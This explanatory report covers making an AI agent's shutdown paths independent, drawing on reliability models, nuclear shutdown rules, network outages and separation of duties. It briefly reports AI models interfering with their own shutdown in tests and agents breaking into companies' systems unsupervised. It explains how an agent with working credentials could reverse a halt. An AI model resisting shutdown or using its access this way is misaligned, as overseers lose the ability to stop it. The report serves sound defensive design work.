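# Whether an AI system's shutdown paths are independent, and how to separate their credentials and permissions

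## What a shutdown path is and when two paths are independent

A shutdown path is one complete way of halting an AI system, from the person or monitor that triggers the halt to the component that carries it out. Organisations that run AI systems usually have several. An operator can send a stop command, an administrator can revoke the system's passwords and keys, a network engineer can cut its connections, and someone with access to the machines can switch them off. How many separate safeguards these provide depends on what they have in common. If all four begin with a login to the same service, an outage of that service disables them all, and an intruder who controls the service can undo them.

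Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch turns them off. The legal scholar Perez (2026) makes the same point about organisations in *The Law of Stop*, where many actors each control a part and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Public debate nonetheless tends to picture a single switch, and members of the US Congress have proposed a kill-switch law under that name. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213, and found no stop in roughly eighty percent. Where a system that acts on its own could have had a stop but did not, it mostly lacked the technical capacity rather than the legal authority. These figures are approximate because language models did the coding, but they suggest that many organisations lack even one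 working shutdown path.

### Why an agent outlasts its process

An AI agent is a model together with the software that lets it act, commonly called the harness. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes the harness as connecting the model to files, accounts and tools and determining what actions the agent can take. The harness turns some of the model's output into actions such as querying a database, making a payment or creating a server. Joint 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts also includes memory and outside data sources among an agent's parts, and notes that some agents can create sub-agents to handle pieces of a task.

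To do any of this, an agent needs credentials. A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that lets whoever holds it act under an identity. A service that receives a valid token often cannot determine whether it came from the intended program, a second copy of that program or a thief.

Ending one process, i.e. one running program on one machine, therefore stops little else. Other copies may be running on other machines. The agent's tokens remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them. Work that the agent has already handed to a queue or a scheduler can continue without it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines the signals that operators usually take as proof of a stop and lists what each does not prove. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that some endpoint accepted or attempted the request. A process exit shows only that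 one process has ended. A revoked token no longer works at the service that issued it, but other credentials derived from it may still work, and jobs that other services accepted before the revocation may still run.

In Zhu and Wang's example, a remote worker program takes jobs from a queue under two separate authorisations, A and B. Work under A places a message in the queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token that started it and watches the local process exit. All three signals are accurate, but the worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real effect. Deleting the worker would prevent that but would also stop legitimate work under B. Zhu and Wang tested late effects of this kind in a small test suite. The effect went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone and in the one run that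 only retired the original authority. Adding a barrier at the receiving end blocked it in both runs that used one. The tests involved no real provider, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs.

Stopping an agent can also trigger another task. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. According to Lu, a full shutdown cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules, revokes access and covers every program that the agent has started or delegated work to.

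### Five layers and an ordinary halt at each

An agent's ability to act rests on five layers, and an organisation can intervene at any of them.

| Layer | What it contains | An ordinary halt | What may stay active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Physical and virtual machines | An administrator terminates the machine | Copies on other machines |
| Identity | Accounts and tokens | An administrator disables the agent's account and revokes its tokens | Jobs that other services have already accepted |
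| Network | Connections between machines and to the internet | An engineer adds a firewall rule that blocks the agent's traffic | Processes behind the block, and work already sent out |
| Tool | Outside services that the agent calls | The owner of a service refuses the agent's calls | Calls to every other service |
| Control | Software that starts, schedules and configures agents | An operator sends a stop command and disables the schedule | Programs that the control software has no record of |

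The identity layer usually centres on an identity provider, the service that authenticates people and programs and issues the tokens that other systems accept. Staff log in through it, and in many organisations the agents do too, so many shutdown paths involve it.

None of these halts requires unusual technology. The practitioners in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent workload its own identity that an administrator can revoke, routing tool calls through a gateway that can inspect them, and issuing credentials that expire. Some products work at more than one layer. Axios reports that an operator can use MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The claim that the halt holds even when an agent tries to evade it comes from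 MuleSoft itself.

Stopping an AI system at a single layer is often not enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop where participants discussed why isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach several tools and connected services.

Other documents divide the layers differently. In incident practices published in October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies tell operators to monitor the model, harness, host and network, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security vendor's chief operating officer objects that this list omits identity, the layer through which a deployed agent acts. He has a commercial interest in this objection, but it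 is sound for shutdown, because an agent whose tokens still work can act from any machine that holds them.

### One path from trigger to effect

OpenAI's current procedure, as Axios describes it, begins with an automated monitor that reads the model's intermediate reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This procedure involves many steps, which the following invented example shows.

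A retailer runs an agent that issues refunds. A monitor reading the agent's log feed detects a burst of odd payments and calls a paging service, which rings the on-call engineer's phone. She signs in on her laptop through the identity provider, which requires her to confirm on the same phone. With the resulting token, she opens the operations console, selects the agent and presses stop. The console uses its own service account to pass the command to the scheduler, which contacts a small program on each machine to end the agent's processes.

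The path has eleven parts, not counting the network links between them: a log feed, a monitor, a paging service, an engineer, a phone, a laptop, an identity provider, a console, a service account, a scheduler and a program on the machine. It uses the phone for two purposes. Refunds already queued at the payment provider will still go out.

Automation removes some items from this list and adds others. OpenAI says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. In the retailer's case, that would remove the engineer, her phone and her laptop, but add the account under which the automation acts. It would also leave nobody to notice if the monitor stopped reporting.

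### What a path needs, and who can undo it

The two important questions about any shutdown path are what must be available for it to work and who or what could block or reverse it. An auditor who treats these as the same question and asks only about availability will miss the people or systems that could do either.

Suppose the retailer has a second path, in which a network engineer adds a firewall rule that cuts off the agent's machines. Suppose also that every night the retailer's deployment pipeline, the software that installs new versions and settings, rewrites the scheduler's settings and the firewall's rules from a stored file.

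| | Stop command | Network block |
|---|---|---|
| What must be available | The eleven elements above | Network engineer, laptop, identity provider, firewall's management page |
| Who or what could block or reverse it | Whoever controls any of those elements; anyone who can restart agents; the deployment pipeline | Whoever controls any of those elements; any other firewall administrator; the deployment pipeline |

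Both halts still work if the pipeline breaks, so a diagram of dependencies would leave it out. But the pipeline's next nightly run will delete the emergency firewall rule and switch the agent back on without anyone intending it. Anyone who can edit the stored file can do the same on purpose. The identity provider appears in both columns because both engineers log in through it, which is a more familiar kind of dependency.

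An element is lost if it is unavailable when someone needs it, and captured if an adversary or the AI system can use it. A shared element is any account, service, network link, software component or person whose loss or capture defeats two or more shutdown paths. At the retailer, either the loss or the capture of the identity provider would defeat at least two paths, while the pipeline is dangerous only if captured.

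The same pair of paths can pass one test and fail the other. For example, an agent may have tokens that the identity provider must renew every fifteen minutes. An administrator can revoke the agent's access through the provider or wait for the tokens to expire. If the provider goes down, revocation fails, but the tokens can't be renewed either, so the agent loses access within fifteen minutes, assuming the services it calls check expiry times. If an intruder controls the provider, revocation fails and the renewals continue, so neither path works.

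### Three threats

How much a shared element matters depends on what might go wrong with it, and three threats need separate treatment.

The first is an accident or outage, such as a failed server, an expired certificate, or an engineer who sleeps through an alert. Accidents cause loss and sometimes, as with the pipeline, an unintended reversal. They are not aimed at the element whose failure would do the most damage, but the failure of a widely used service disables many paths.

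Human intruders and insiders look for access they can misuse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. An insider may not need to steal credentials. In one scenario from the guidance, a malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

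The remaining threat is an AI system that has gained privileges and uses them against the halt. In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* treats the July 2026 incident as a real-world warning. In that incident, which was not a deliberate shutdown test, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of two companies' systems with no human directing the individual steps. For the engineer, an agent differs from a human intruder mainly in that it starts with working credentials, because its job requires them. If the agent's own service account can restart agents or edit the pipeline's stored file, the agent can reverse a halt without breaking into anything.

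Under the US practices of October 2026, an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) is a significant action that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed, which excludes an agent obeying an attacker's hidden prompt. Separating human from AI threats this way helps in assigning blame and reporting incidents, but it does little for the design of a shutdown path, since the agent can reach the same systems whoever prompted it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices also call for shutdown policies that cover both outages of monitors and tampering with them. That detail is more useful here because an outage is loss, while tampering usually requires some degree of capture.

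### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Redundancy means having more than one shutdown path. Diversity means having paths of different kinds, such as a stop command at the control layer and a block at the network layer. Paths are independent if they share no element, which is judged against stated kinds of failure and attack.

Organisations easily confuse redundancy, diversity and independence. Two operations consoles behind the same login give the retailer redundancy but little diversity or independence. Its stop command and its network block are diverse, but they are not independent, because a single outage at the identity provider disables both. Lu notes a similar limit for supervisors that assess an agent's proposed actions. Different supervisors may rely on the same incorrect information, so their agreement does not by itself establish safety. The Australian Signals Directorate and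 its partners advise using multiple, overlapping layers of security controls, which requires redundancy and some diversity. An organisation could follow that advice and still run every layer from one administrator's account. Multiplying two paths' separate failure rates gives a valid estimate of the chance that they fail together only if the failures are unrelated.

A claim that two paths are independent also has to specify the threat, because almost any two paths in one organisation share something. Two firewalls of the same model with separate administrators and logins are independent against one stolen password, but not against a flaw in the manufacturer's software. Some sharing is harmless. If the stop command and the agent depend on the same power supply, a power cut disables the command but also halts the agent, provided that no copy of the agent runs elsewhere.

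The retailer could make its two shutdown paths more independent by giving the network engineer a login that bypasses the identity provider and by removing the firewall's rules from the pipeline. It could then claim that neither an identity outage nor the theft of one engineer's account would disable both paths, as long as neither account has power over the other path. An auditor can check that claim, but not a general one such as "We have two independent kill switches."

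## Why several shutdown paths can fail together

An outage of the retailer's identity provider disables both the stop command and the network block. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail because of one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the effect of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the problem, beginning with a 1975 guideline.

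When two shutdown paths fail together, the cause is often a component they share, but separate components can also fail together if they are similar. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups reactor components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, and these usually resemble each other in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Two firewalls of the same model would form such a group, because one software flaw could disable both.

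### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify how often shutdown paths fail together. Suppose a path fails on a fraction p of demands, the occasions when someone needs it. The model attributes a share β of these failures to a shared cause and the rest to causes that affect only that path. Its main assumption is that every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs, as stated in *Beta Factor Model*, part of the software vendor PTC's documentation.

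There are then two ways for all n paths to fail on the same demand. Each path may fail for its own reasons, which has probability ((1−β)p)^n, or the shared cause may occur once, which has probability βp. Adding the two gives

P(all n paths fail) ≈ ((1−β)p)^n + βp

The result is approximate because the sum double-counts the rare demands on which both things happen.

Suppose each of two shutdown paths fails on 5% of demands (p = 0.05), and a shared cause accounts for a fifth of those failures (β = 0.2). Each path then fails from its own faults on 4% of demands, and the shared cause disables both on 1%. Both paths fail together with probability 0.04² + 0.01 = 0.0116, or on 1.16% of demands. An auditor who assumed the paths were independent and multiplied their failure rates would get 0.05², or 0.25%, understating the risk by a factor of more than four.

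| Number of paths | All fail, with β = 0.2 | All fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.16% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 1.006% | 0.0125% |
| 5 | 1.00001% | 0.00003% |

Adding more paths barely helps because it reduces only the first term of the formula and leaves the second term, βp, unchanged. With two paths the first term is already down to 0.16%, so more paths can remove at most that much. Reducing what the paths share helps more. If the retailer halved β to 0.1 and kept only two paths, they would fail together on about 0.70% of demands, which is lower than any number of paths could achieve at β = 0.2.

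These values of p and β are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic. Nuclear analysts can estimate such parameters from databases of past equipment failures, but an organisation that has halted its agents only a handful of times has very little data. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every path, when a real one might disable only three out of five. The 1% floor is therefore probably too high for paths that overlap only in part. More detailed models give separate probabilities to causes that disable two components, three components and so on. An auditor learns more from the cut sets, which are the combinations of elements whose joint loss or capture defeats every path.

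### Why the model understates an adversary

The beta-factor model treats failures as random, but an intruder who wants an agent to keep running chooses what to attack. If capturing the identity provider defeats both of the retailer's paths, the intruder has no reason to attack the scheduler and the firewall separately. In such attacks, the share of failures with a common cause is close to one. If an intruder has a 10% chance of capturing the provider, the chance that all the paths relying on it fail in that attack is at least 10%, whether the retailer has two such paths or five. The provider's uptime record can't be used to estimate the intruder's chance of success, because a service can be available 99.99% of the time and still have an administrator with a weak password.

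In an ordinary accident, the need for a halt and the failure of a shutdown path are mostly unrelated. An agent issuing odd refunds doesn't crash the firewall's management page, for example. The problem is worse when an intruder or the agent itself has interfered with the halt, because the same event then creates the need for the halt and disables it. A path that worked in 95 of 100 routine tests could then fail every time. Percentages make sense for accidents, but when planning for adversaries it makes sense to ask which elements they would have to capture and how difficult each capture would be.

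### What nuclear regulators require

Nuclear regulators have long required separation in shutdown equipment. The US General Design Criteria, which date from 1971 and appear in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, set minimum requirements for water-cooled nuclear power plants. They count all the failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure. A system that must survive any single failure therefore has to survive the loss of everything that one event can disable. By that definition, an outage of the retailer's identity provider is a single failure, and it disables both of the retailer's shutdown paths.

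Criterion 22 covers the protection system, the equipment that detects danger and starts a shutdown. Its redundant channels are separate sets of sensors and circuits that do the same job. The protection function must keep working despite the effects of natural phenomena, normal operation, maintenance, testing and accidents on these channels, unless the designer can justify the arrangement on some other basis. The criterion also requires diversity, such as different components or principles of operation, as far as is practical.

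Under criterion 24, designers must separate the protection system from the control systems that run the reactor. The two may share a component only if the protection system would still meet all its requirements after that component failed. The retailer's stop command would not pass this test on its own, because the same scheduler runs the agent and carries out the stop. If the scheduler hangs, the agent's processes continue and the stop command is not carried out.

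Criterion 26 requires two independent systems, based on different design principles, to control reactivity, which governs how fast the nuclear reaction grows or dies away. One must use control rods. The other has to handle only the slower changes from planned, normal changes in power, so the criterion does not require two equally fast emergency stops. A rough equivalent for an AI agent would be a stop command combined with short-lived tokens, which take longer to have an effect but work on a different principle.

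A separate US rule covers failure of a reactor's automatic shutdown. According to the text on CustomsMobile, pressurised-water reactors need backup equipment that starts emergency feedwater and stops the turbine. This equipment must be diverse from the failed trip system and independent of it from the sensor output to the final actuation device. Because the requirement starts at the sensor output, it does not rule out both systems using the same sensors. An organisation that lets two of its AI shutdown paths read the same log feed accepts a similar compromise, because an agent that can alter the feed can hide its activity from both.

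Canada went further by requiring two independent shutdown systems in reactors licensed for construction after 1 January 1977, unless the regulator approves otherwise, according to a Canadian standard excerpted by GlobalSpec. In CANDU reactors, the Canadian heavy-water design, one system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. CSA Group's *CSA N290.1:13 (R2023)* defines a shutdown system as including detection, actuation and the means of shutdown, which corresponds closely to a complete shutdown path. By that definition, two ways of ending an agent's processes would not count as two systems if both relied on a single monitor.

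These rules are a good precedent for accidents and a weaker one for attacks. Criterion 22's list of conditions doesn't include sabotage, and the introduction to the US criteria still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that need further work. Control rods also don't have passwords that an attacker could steal. But the practice of writing down which sharing is acceptable also applies to AI shutdown paths. For instance, criterion 17 requires two physically independent circuits to bring in power from the grid but expressly permits them to share a switchyard.

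The US requirements may soon become more flexible. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would let plants deviate from the criteria without a formal exemption.

### Two outages that blocked their own repair

Facebook in 2021 and Rogers in 2022 both lost their networks during maintenance, one of the conditions listed in criterion 22. At both companies, engineers' access to the machines that had gone wrong depended on the network that had failed. An AI operator would be trying to stop a service rather than restore one, but would also need access to machines that had gone wrong.

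According to Facebook (2021), engineers issued a maintenance command on 4 October 2021 to assess capacity on the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command accidentally took down every backbone connection. An audit tool should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

The disconnection then set off a safeguard. Facebook's name servers, which translate web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use, stop advertising their location to the internet when they can't reach the data centres. This helps when one site has a bad connection, because traffic can go to another. This time every site lost contact, so all the name servers became unreachable, though they were still running. Having them in many places protected Facebook against a local fault but not against this one, because they all used the same rule and depended on the same backbone.

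Facebook also had out-of-band access, a separate route for managing equipment when the main network is down. That route failed too, and Facebook gives no reason. Losing the name servers broke many of the internal tools engineers would normally use to investigate. The company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security and hardware designed to resist tampering slowed them down. Communications of the ACM repeats news reports that engineers could not get into the buildings, while Facebook mentions only that activating the access procedures took extra time.

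Facebook considers better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is a reasonable judgement for a social network, which does little harm while it is offline. It is less convincing for a shutdown path, because an agent inside one data centre could keep working while engineers were still trying to reach the machines. Facebook had practised for the loss of a whole region in its "storm" drills, but had never simulated the loss of the global backbone.

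An outage at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, began early on 8 July 2022, lasted about 26 hours and cut off more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for the Canadian regulator, traces the outage to a change in router settings. Staff removed a filter while tidying configuration files, and the resulting flood of routing information crashed the core routers within minutes. The wireless and wireline networks both ran through that core, so customers lost mobile, home phone and internet service together.

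The network that Rogers used to manage its equipment relied on the same core. Remote staff could not log in to it, and the operations centre had no backup connection from another provider. Employees also used Rogers' own mobile and internet services to talk to each other, so the company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors. Without the error logs from the failed routers, staff needed about 14 hours to find the cause. The operator of an AI system in the same position could not have used the console, logged in remotely or phoned a colleague who might have switched the machines off by hand.

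Rogers had rated its seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but an algorithm in its change-approval process lowered the rating for the sixth phase to "Low" after the earlier phases went well. This removed the requirement for extra approvals and laboratory tests. Earlier successes are poor evidence that a different change is safe, just as passing several easy tests is poor evidence that a shutdown path will work under harder conditions.

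Xona Partners did not call the shared core a design flaw, because many operators combine their networks to balance cost and performance. Rogers' *Responses to new RFIs* (2022), filed with the regulator, estimates the capital cost of separating the company's wireless and wireline networks at C$261 million, before operating costs. The separation was still unfinished when Xona Partners wrote its assessment, but Rogers had already built a separate management network, bought backup connections from other providers and given its incident teams phones that didn't depend on its own service. In a July 2026 letter listed in the CRTC's *General Information*, Rogers says that all the measures Xona recommended are in place and working, though this is the company's own assessment.

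An organisation with a limited budget can follow the order in which Rogers made these changes, separating the means of reaching and halting its agents before it separates the systems on which they run. It can add a backup connection to the firewall, a phone on another network and an emergency account outside the normal login system without rebuilding its infrastructure.

### False stops and voting

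Adding shutdown paths also makes it more likely that an AI system will be stopped by mistake. Suppose the retailer has two automatic paths, and each wrongly halts the refund agent on 1% of days, independently of the other. The agent is then wrongly stopped on about 2% of days, or seven days a year. With five such paths, it is wrongly stopped on 4.9% of days, or about eighteen a year. Going from two paths to five therefore adds about eleven days of disruption a year, but in the earlier example it reduced the chance of joint failure only from 1.16% to 1.00% of demands.

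False stops may also weaken the shutdown paths, because staff who keep having to restart an agent are tempted to raise the alarm threshold or switch off the monitor. An attacker who obtains the credentials for any one path can also halt the agent, and may do so to disrupt a hospital or payment system that relies on it.

Designers also have to choose what a shutdown path does when it breaks. Criterion 23 of the US rules requires a protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or becomes disconnected. An agent that stops when it loses contact with its monitor follows the same principle. This protects against a failed monitor, but it also means that every monitor outage causes a false stop. Similarly, Facebook's name servers withdrew their network routes after losing contact with the data centres.

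Engineers often use voting to balance missed stops against false stops. In a two-out-of-four scheme, four channels monitor the same danger, and the system stops when any two signal a stop. A single faulty channel therefore cannot cause a false stop or prevent a necessary one. The following figures assume that each channel misses 5% of real dangers and raises a false alarm on 1% of days, that the channels err independently, and that alarms on the same day count toward the same vote.

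| Rule for stopping | Real dangers missed | Days with a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 5% | 1% |
| Any one of four | 0.0006% | 3.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Any two of four | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| All four | 18.5% | 0.000001% |

Two-out-of-four performs well in both columns, with one false stop in about four and a half years. The fourth channel also helps with maintenance. Criterion 21 requires that engineers can test channels while the reactor is running, and that removing one from service should not normally take the system below its minimum redundancy. With one of four channels out for testing, any two of the remaining three can still trigger a stop, so the system can tolerate a failure in one of them. If a two-out-of-three scheme has a channel out for testing, both of the others must work, unless the system counts the missing channel as a vote to stop.

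Voting also gives some protection against attackers. An attacker has to capture two of the four channels to force a stop and three to prevent one. However, the channels share the component that counts the votes, and whoever captures it can do either. The channels may also have shared faults. If β is 0.2, a two-out-of-four scheme misses about 1.02% of real dangers instead of 0.05%, because the shared cause makes all four channels fail together. False alarms can also have a common cause. For example, a product recall could produce a burst of legitimate refunds that every monitor flags as suspicious.

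Voting works best when the channels measure the same thing, as four pressure sensors on one vessel do. An AI monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and another that watches its network traffic are more diverse, but some dangers will be visible to only one of them, and a rule that requires two votes would discard that warning. The retailer could apply voting to several similar payment monitors and let a different kind of monitor alert an engineer directly. It should also keep the network block outside the vote, so that the engineer can still cut the agent off if the vote counter is compromised or broken.

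## Dividing the powers to stop, restart and disable the stop

If the retailer keeps the network block outside the vote, one engineer can cut the agent off on her own judgement. She shouldn't also be able to remove the block alone, rewrite the firewall's rules or delete the record of what she did. Separation of duties means dividing the powers over a sensitive operation so that no single holder can misuse it alone. In *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, Li, Tripunitara and Wang trace the idea in computing to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson.

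Two principles from 1975 matter most for shutdown. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Least common mechanism means minimising any mechanism that several users share and all depend on. The first principle can fail without the second. If the retailer requires two engineers to approve a restart and both sign in through the identity provider, an intruder who takes control of the provider can sign in as both. At least one approver therefore needs a login that doesn't depend on the provider.

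Clark and Wilson wrote about commercial systems, where preventing fraud and error in the records often matters more than secrecy. Under one of their rules, whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. Similarly, an engineer who changes a shutdown path's stop command should not also be the one to confirm that it still works.

Separation of duties is now a standard control. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, cites two entries in SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls: AC-5, on separation of duties, and AU-9, on protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. Another entry, AC-6, covers least privilege, the principle that people and programs should have only the access their work requires. An organisation needs both AC-5 and AC-6, because least privilege alone would let one engineer hold every power over the stop if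 her job included them all.

### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, no one may ever hold both roles in a given pair. For example, the retailer could bar anyone who maintains the stop command from managing its logs. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but not use both in the same transaction. For example, any of four engineers could request a restart and any of the other three could approve it, and the two could swap roles the next day.

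Static separation is easier to audit, because a list of accounts and permissions is enough to check it. Dynamic separation also requires software that records who made each request. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic policy from commercial practice that the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria of the time could not implement on their own. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which enforced a sensible policy that included separation of duty but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. An auditor should therefore check what one person can actually do, as well as whether the design matches a standard model.

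### Five powers over a stop

The table assigns a different role to each of five powers: triggering a stop, restarting the system, changing the stop mechanism, granting access to it and erasing its logs.

| Role | Power | Should not also hold | What the combination would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Trigger a stop | Erase logs | Halting the agent for private reasons and removing the evidence |
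| Restart approver | Approve a restart, with a second person | Change the stop | Bringing back an agent that the approver has just made harder to stop |
| Platform engineer | Propose changes to the stop mechanism | Erase logs | Weakening the stop without anyone noticing until a halt fails |
| Access administrator | Grant access | Any of the other four powers | Supplying a second account to approve the administrator's own request |
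| Log keeper | Delete old logs | Any of the other four powers | Hiding misuse of that power |

Some combinations of these powers are safe. The on-call engineer can also serve as a restart approver, because she can't complete a restart alone. A platform engineer can trigger a stop, as long as someone else tests any changes he makes to the stop mechanism.

The power to grant access needs the most care because its holder can use it to obtain the others. An auditor has to check each account's effective permission, which is everything the account can do, including powers it could grant itself or reach through other accounts. Anyone who can edit the file that the retailer's deployment pipeline applies each night can effectively restart the agent and change the stop, which are two of the five powers. The retailer should ensure that stopping the agent places a hold that the pipeline can't clear.

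Deleting old logs is a legitimate task, but nobody needs to delete recent ones. A copy in an account that neither the engineers nor the agent can write to would survive most attempts to delete the logs. Logs can also lose entries without anyone erasing them. When Jing had two programs write to one log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs 31.32% did. Locking the file during each write reduced the loss to zero but made writing about 4.5 times slower.

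### One person to stop, two to restart

One authorised person should be able to stop an AI system, but restarting it or weakening the stop should require two. The main reason is that a mistaken stop at the retailer delays refunds until someone restarts the agent, while a mistaken restart could send out payments that the retailer never recovers. Waiting for a second approver is also safer before a restart, when the agent is off, than before a stop, when it is still running.

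Requiring two people to trigger a stop also makes it less reliable. Suppose three engineers are authorized, and each has a 90% chance of being reachable in time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is reachable is 99.9%, but the chance that at least two are is only 97.2%, so a two-person rule would raise the share of failed stops from 0.1% to 2.8%.

An engineer can weaken a stop without switching it off, for example by raising a monitor's alarm threshold, exempting one agent from a firewall rule or removing a colleague's right to press the button. A change that looks like a repair can also weaken the stop, so the simplest rule is to require two people for every change. This delays genuine repairs, but any one person can keep the agent halted in the meantime.

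The retailer can limit the damage from an intruder or a disgruntled employee who misuses the right to stop by letting each holder stop only the agents they are responsible for, and by keeping a record of stops that holders can't erase. Removing the right from someone who misuses it should also take two people, or an intruder could remove it from the honest holders. Where an interruption is itself dangerous, as in a hospital, the stop procedure needs to transfer the work to staff or to a simpler program.

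False alarms cause long downtime mainly when the second approver is slow. With seven wrong stops a year, as in the earlier example, an approver who takes 20 minutes to respond adds about two hours and twenty minutes of downtime a year. One who is asleep and takes eight hours each time adds 56 hours. This is a good reason to put restart approvers on a rota. Without one, staff will be tempted to share a password, which would let one person give both approvals.

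The system also needs a default for when nobody answers. In Jing's design, an unanswered request for approval counts as a refusal, which is the right default for a restart. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms also favours halting.

### Keeping enough people available

Separation of duties limits what one person can do, but if an organisation divides the powers too finely, a few absences will leave nobody able to act. Li and colleagues studied this opposing requirement after Hurricane Katrina, when an emergency could both demand a response and keep staff away. They define a resiliency policy by four quantities, written rp⟨P, s, d, t⟩:

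- P is the set of permissions that a task requires.
- s is the number of absent people the organisation must tolerate.
- d is the number of separate teams that must still be able to do the task.
- t is the largest permitted team.

An organisation satisfies the policy if, whichever s people are missing, it can still form d non-overlapping teams of at most t people each, where the members of each team together hold every permission in P.

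In one example, five people in a business office share the three permissions needed to release funds, and only three of them can endorse a request. The office can still release funds after losing any two people, but losing three could prevent it, because those three might be the endorsers. The office can still form two complete teams after losing any one person, but it can't always do so after losing two.

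When one team of any size is enough, the check is simple. The organisation counts the holders of each permission and takes the smallest count, which Li and colleagues call the tolerance bound. It can tolerate s absences if the bound is greater than s. Requiring several teams or limiting their size makes the general problem NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is often manageable in practice. Li and colleagues' program solved cases with up to 100 users and ten permissions in about two seconds, allowing for three absences, and a shutdown rota is far smaller than that.

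The same notation shows why stopping and restarting need different rules. For a stop, the retailer wants t = 1, so that one person can do everything the task requires. If one engineer could sign in to the console but only another could press stop, the retailer would fail that test however many staff it had. For a restart, it wants a separation-of-duty policy, written ssod⟨P, k⟩, under which no group smaller than k holds all the permissions. With k = 2, no one can restart the agent alone. An organisation can't apply both rules to the same set of permissions, because one person holding all of them would satisfy the first rule but violate the second.

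Suppose one person must request a restart and another must approve it. Under static separation, the retailer appoints separate requesters and approvers, and it needs s + 1 of each to tolerate s absences. Under dynamic separation, anyone in a single pool can request or approve a restart, but not both for the same restart, so the retailer needs only s + 2 people to tolerate s absences.

| Absences tolerated | Staff needed with separate roles | Staff needed with one pool |
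|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |

Restarting the agent can require any two accounts from a single pool, or one account from each separate role. The single pool is cheaper but slightly easier to attack, because an intruder can steal any two accounts instead of needing one from each role.

Resiliency policies deal with the loss of approvers, so captured accounts need a separate calculation. Suppose an intruder controls one engineer's account and uses it to refuse every restart while another engineer is on holiday. A pool of four still has two honest people who can give the two approvals needed to restart the agent, and the intruder can't restart it alone. Tolerating a second absence would take a pool of five. If the intruder captures two accounts, they can approve a restart themselves whatever the size of the pool, and the retailer would have to require three approvals.

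Real restarts often have more steps, such as an investigation, a test and a sign-off, with limits on who may do which. *Resiliency Policies in Access Control Revisited* connects resiliency to the workflow satisfiability problem, the problem of whether an organisation can assign an authorised person to every step without breaking such limits. The retailer could check its own procedure by listing the steps, removing each pair of staff in turn, and seeing whether the remaining staff could still complete every step within the limits.

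### Who the holders report to

Two approvers provide little protection if one manager can tell both of them what to do. That manager is a shared element even if they have no account on any of the systems. The retailer could give its approvers separate logins, phones and permissions and still have one person deciding every restart.

The team that runs an agent should be able to stop it, since it is likely to spot trouble first and to know how to halt the agent cleanly. It should not be the only team with that power, because it may have reasons to delay. If the refund team has a launch on Friday, it faces most of the disruption from stopping the agent on Thursday, while much of the harm from letting a faulty agent run falls on customers or the finance department. Even a reasonable team will then want more evidence before it stops anything. Someone outside the team's reporting line, such as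 a security engineer or a risk officer, should also be able to stop the agent and should be one of the two people who approve a restart. For that approval to be more than a formality, this person needs enough technical knowledge to question the team's explanation.

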